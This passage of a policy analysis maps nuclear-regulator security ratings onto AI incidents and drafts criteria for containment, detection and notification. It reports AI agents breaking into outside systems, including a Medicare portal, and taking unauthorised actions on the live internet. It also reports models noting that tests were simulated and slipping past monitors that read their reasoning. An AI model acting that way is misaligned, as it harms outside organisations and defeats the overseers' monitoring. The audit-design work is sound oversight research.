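Applying the nuclear terms took some stretching. In several places, the assumption behind a term is false for AI developers.

| NRC term | What it assumes | What differs here |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | An outside attacker or an insider must discover a weakness and use it | The model itself acted, and its developer had put it next to the weakness with instructions to break into something |
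| Duration | Each extra day gives an attacker another chance to learn of a gap | Exposure depends on how many runs took place, and with which models |
| Barrier | It keeps intruders away from the plant's vital equipment | It has to keep the model in, and the people it protects are outsiders |
| Clearance | A background check shows whom the plant can trust | Developers run these tests because they do not yet know what the model can do |
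| Human error or programme failure | The fault lies with staff or with the procedures they follow | A reckless model is neither, and could have sound procedures around it |
| Emergency class | Four defined classes tell staff and inspectors how serious an event is | Developers and governments share no such scale |
| Responsible authorities | The plant knows in advance which state and county officials to call | A model can enter the systems of any organisation in any country |

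"Exploitability" is the hardest factor to apply. Unlike the NRC, which has no data on attacks, a developer can count how often its models misuse an opening. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate may understate how often Claude misuses an opening, because the total includes every run in which it might have had internet access, and most of those runs may have given it no opportunity. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the situations as a test that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. An auditor who wanted to replace the NRC's levels with a measured rate would first have to decide which runs to count.

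The rates also depend on whether models behave the same way in a rebuilt test as they would in a real system. In every harmful run with the newer models, the model had first stated, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

A finding's colour can also depend on whether the method counts harm outside the site. In the Claude cases, the harm fell on other companies. Anthropic ran these tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The NRC's impact scale measures damage to the site's own protection, so under a literal reading the impact was low and the finding is Green. The NRC's *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) has the same problem, because inspectors use it to rate harm to the plant's own functions.

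A method that looks for accidental openings would also miss an incident without one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Its conduct was of a similar kind, but this time the testers had deliberately given it access, so an inspector looking for a broken barrier would find the connection working as planned.

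### What an auditor would need to see

In the Medicare case, the most important missing record is of what OpenAI knew before 12 August. According to Information Age's timeline, staff had documented the breach "by" that date, so they may have learned of it earlier. An auditor would also want to know whether any alarm went off in June, who decided to finish the investigation before telling anyone, and whether OpenAI had an unpublished internal procedure for intrusions. OpenAI has described what happened at three other Australian bodies whose websites its agents used in ways it later reviewed, but the public record does not show exactly when each body heard about it. The Australian government has published its review's recommendations but not its findings.

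For the Claude cases, the auditor would need to know the date of the misconfiguration, the number of runs with the connection open, and how Anthropic and Irregular had divided responsibility for checking it. The date would determine whether the finding is White or Yellow. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. Its agreement with METR covers much of this material, giving METR wide-ranging access to transcripts for an initial eight weeks and allowing Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

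### Draft criteria for an AI auditor

The two cases suggest rating three functions separately: containing the model, detecting that it has entered an outside system, and notifying the people affected. A first draft might look like this, with anything less serious than Green treated as minor.

| Function | Green | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: independent barriers still able to stop the model from entering outside systems without permission | One | None, for up to seven days | None, for more than seven days |
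| Detection: time from the model's entry until the developer knows | More than 24 hours, up to seven days | More than seven days, up to 30 | More than 30 days |
| Notification: time from the developer's knowledge until it gives notice | More than 48 hours, up to seven days | More than seven days, up to 30; or a prompt notice with a serious error | More than 30 days |

The time limits are guesses and open to debate. The 48-hour limit comes from OpenAI's supplier terms. The seven-day and 30-day limits are cut-offs that the NRC uses elsewhere in its security methods, and the 24-hour limit has no particular source.

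To rate containment, an auditor would consider what would have stopped the model, whether or not its developer meant to give it internet access, so this test could also work for the British case. A monitor that depends on the model's own account is not independent and should not count as a separate barrier. When Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in these cases.

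Detection and notification need to be timed separately. If the notification clock started only when a developer knew of an incident, the developer could avoid a bad rating by never checking its logs. Starting the clock when the developer should have known would count the same slow detection against it twice. The draft treats a failure to check the logs as a detection failure.

| Function | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, the three cases found in July |
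|---|---|---|
| Containment | Not enough public information | Yellow |
| Detection | Yellow: 54 days | Yellow: at least 85 days for the earliest |
| Notification | White: 29 days | Green: three days |

The companies look equally poor at detection, but they differ in what they did next. Anthropic identified its three cases on Friday 24 July and sent notices on the Monday, which would have missed the 48-hour limit by about a day. By 30 July it had still not managed to reach one of the three organisations. In October its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had not uncovered any unauthorised access to Australian government websites. He said it would have reported any breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which is consistent with its record in July.

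OpenAI's White rating for notification would change to Yellow if its staff knew of the breach on 10 August, two days before the date in the documents, because the notice would then have taken 31 days. The White rating is also milder than the Yellow from the NRC's method, because the draft gives some credit for a late warning and the NRC's 15-minute test gave none.

### Testing the draft on past incidents

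Both incidents shaped the draft, so they cannot be used to test it. An oversight body would need others, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, the British case, and near misses in which a barrier held. It should set the criteria before anyone reads the incident files.

Several auditors could then rate each file separately, without seeing the company's name or one another's ratings. The NRC skipped this step in its trial of the security matrix. The files should cover a range of severity, since auditors who rate almost everything Yellow will agree most of the time by chance. The test also needs a fair number of files, because if two auditors agreed on 16 out of 20, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%.

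To check whether luck affects the ratings, the organisers could write two versions of one file that differ only in whether the model happened to find a real target through an open connection. Both versions should get the same containment rating. The organisers could also check whether auditors using the draft rank cases sensibly by severity. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public already. If auditors rated that episode as severely as the Medicare break-in, the criteria would need rewriting.
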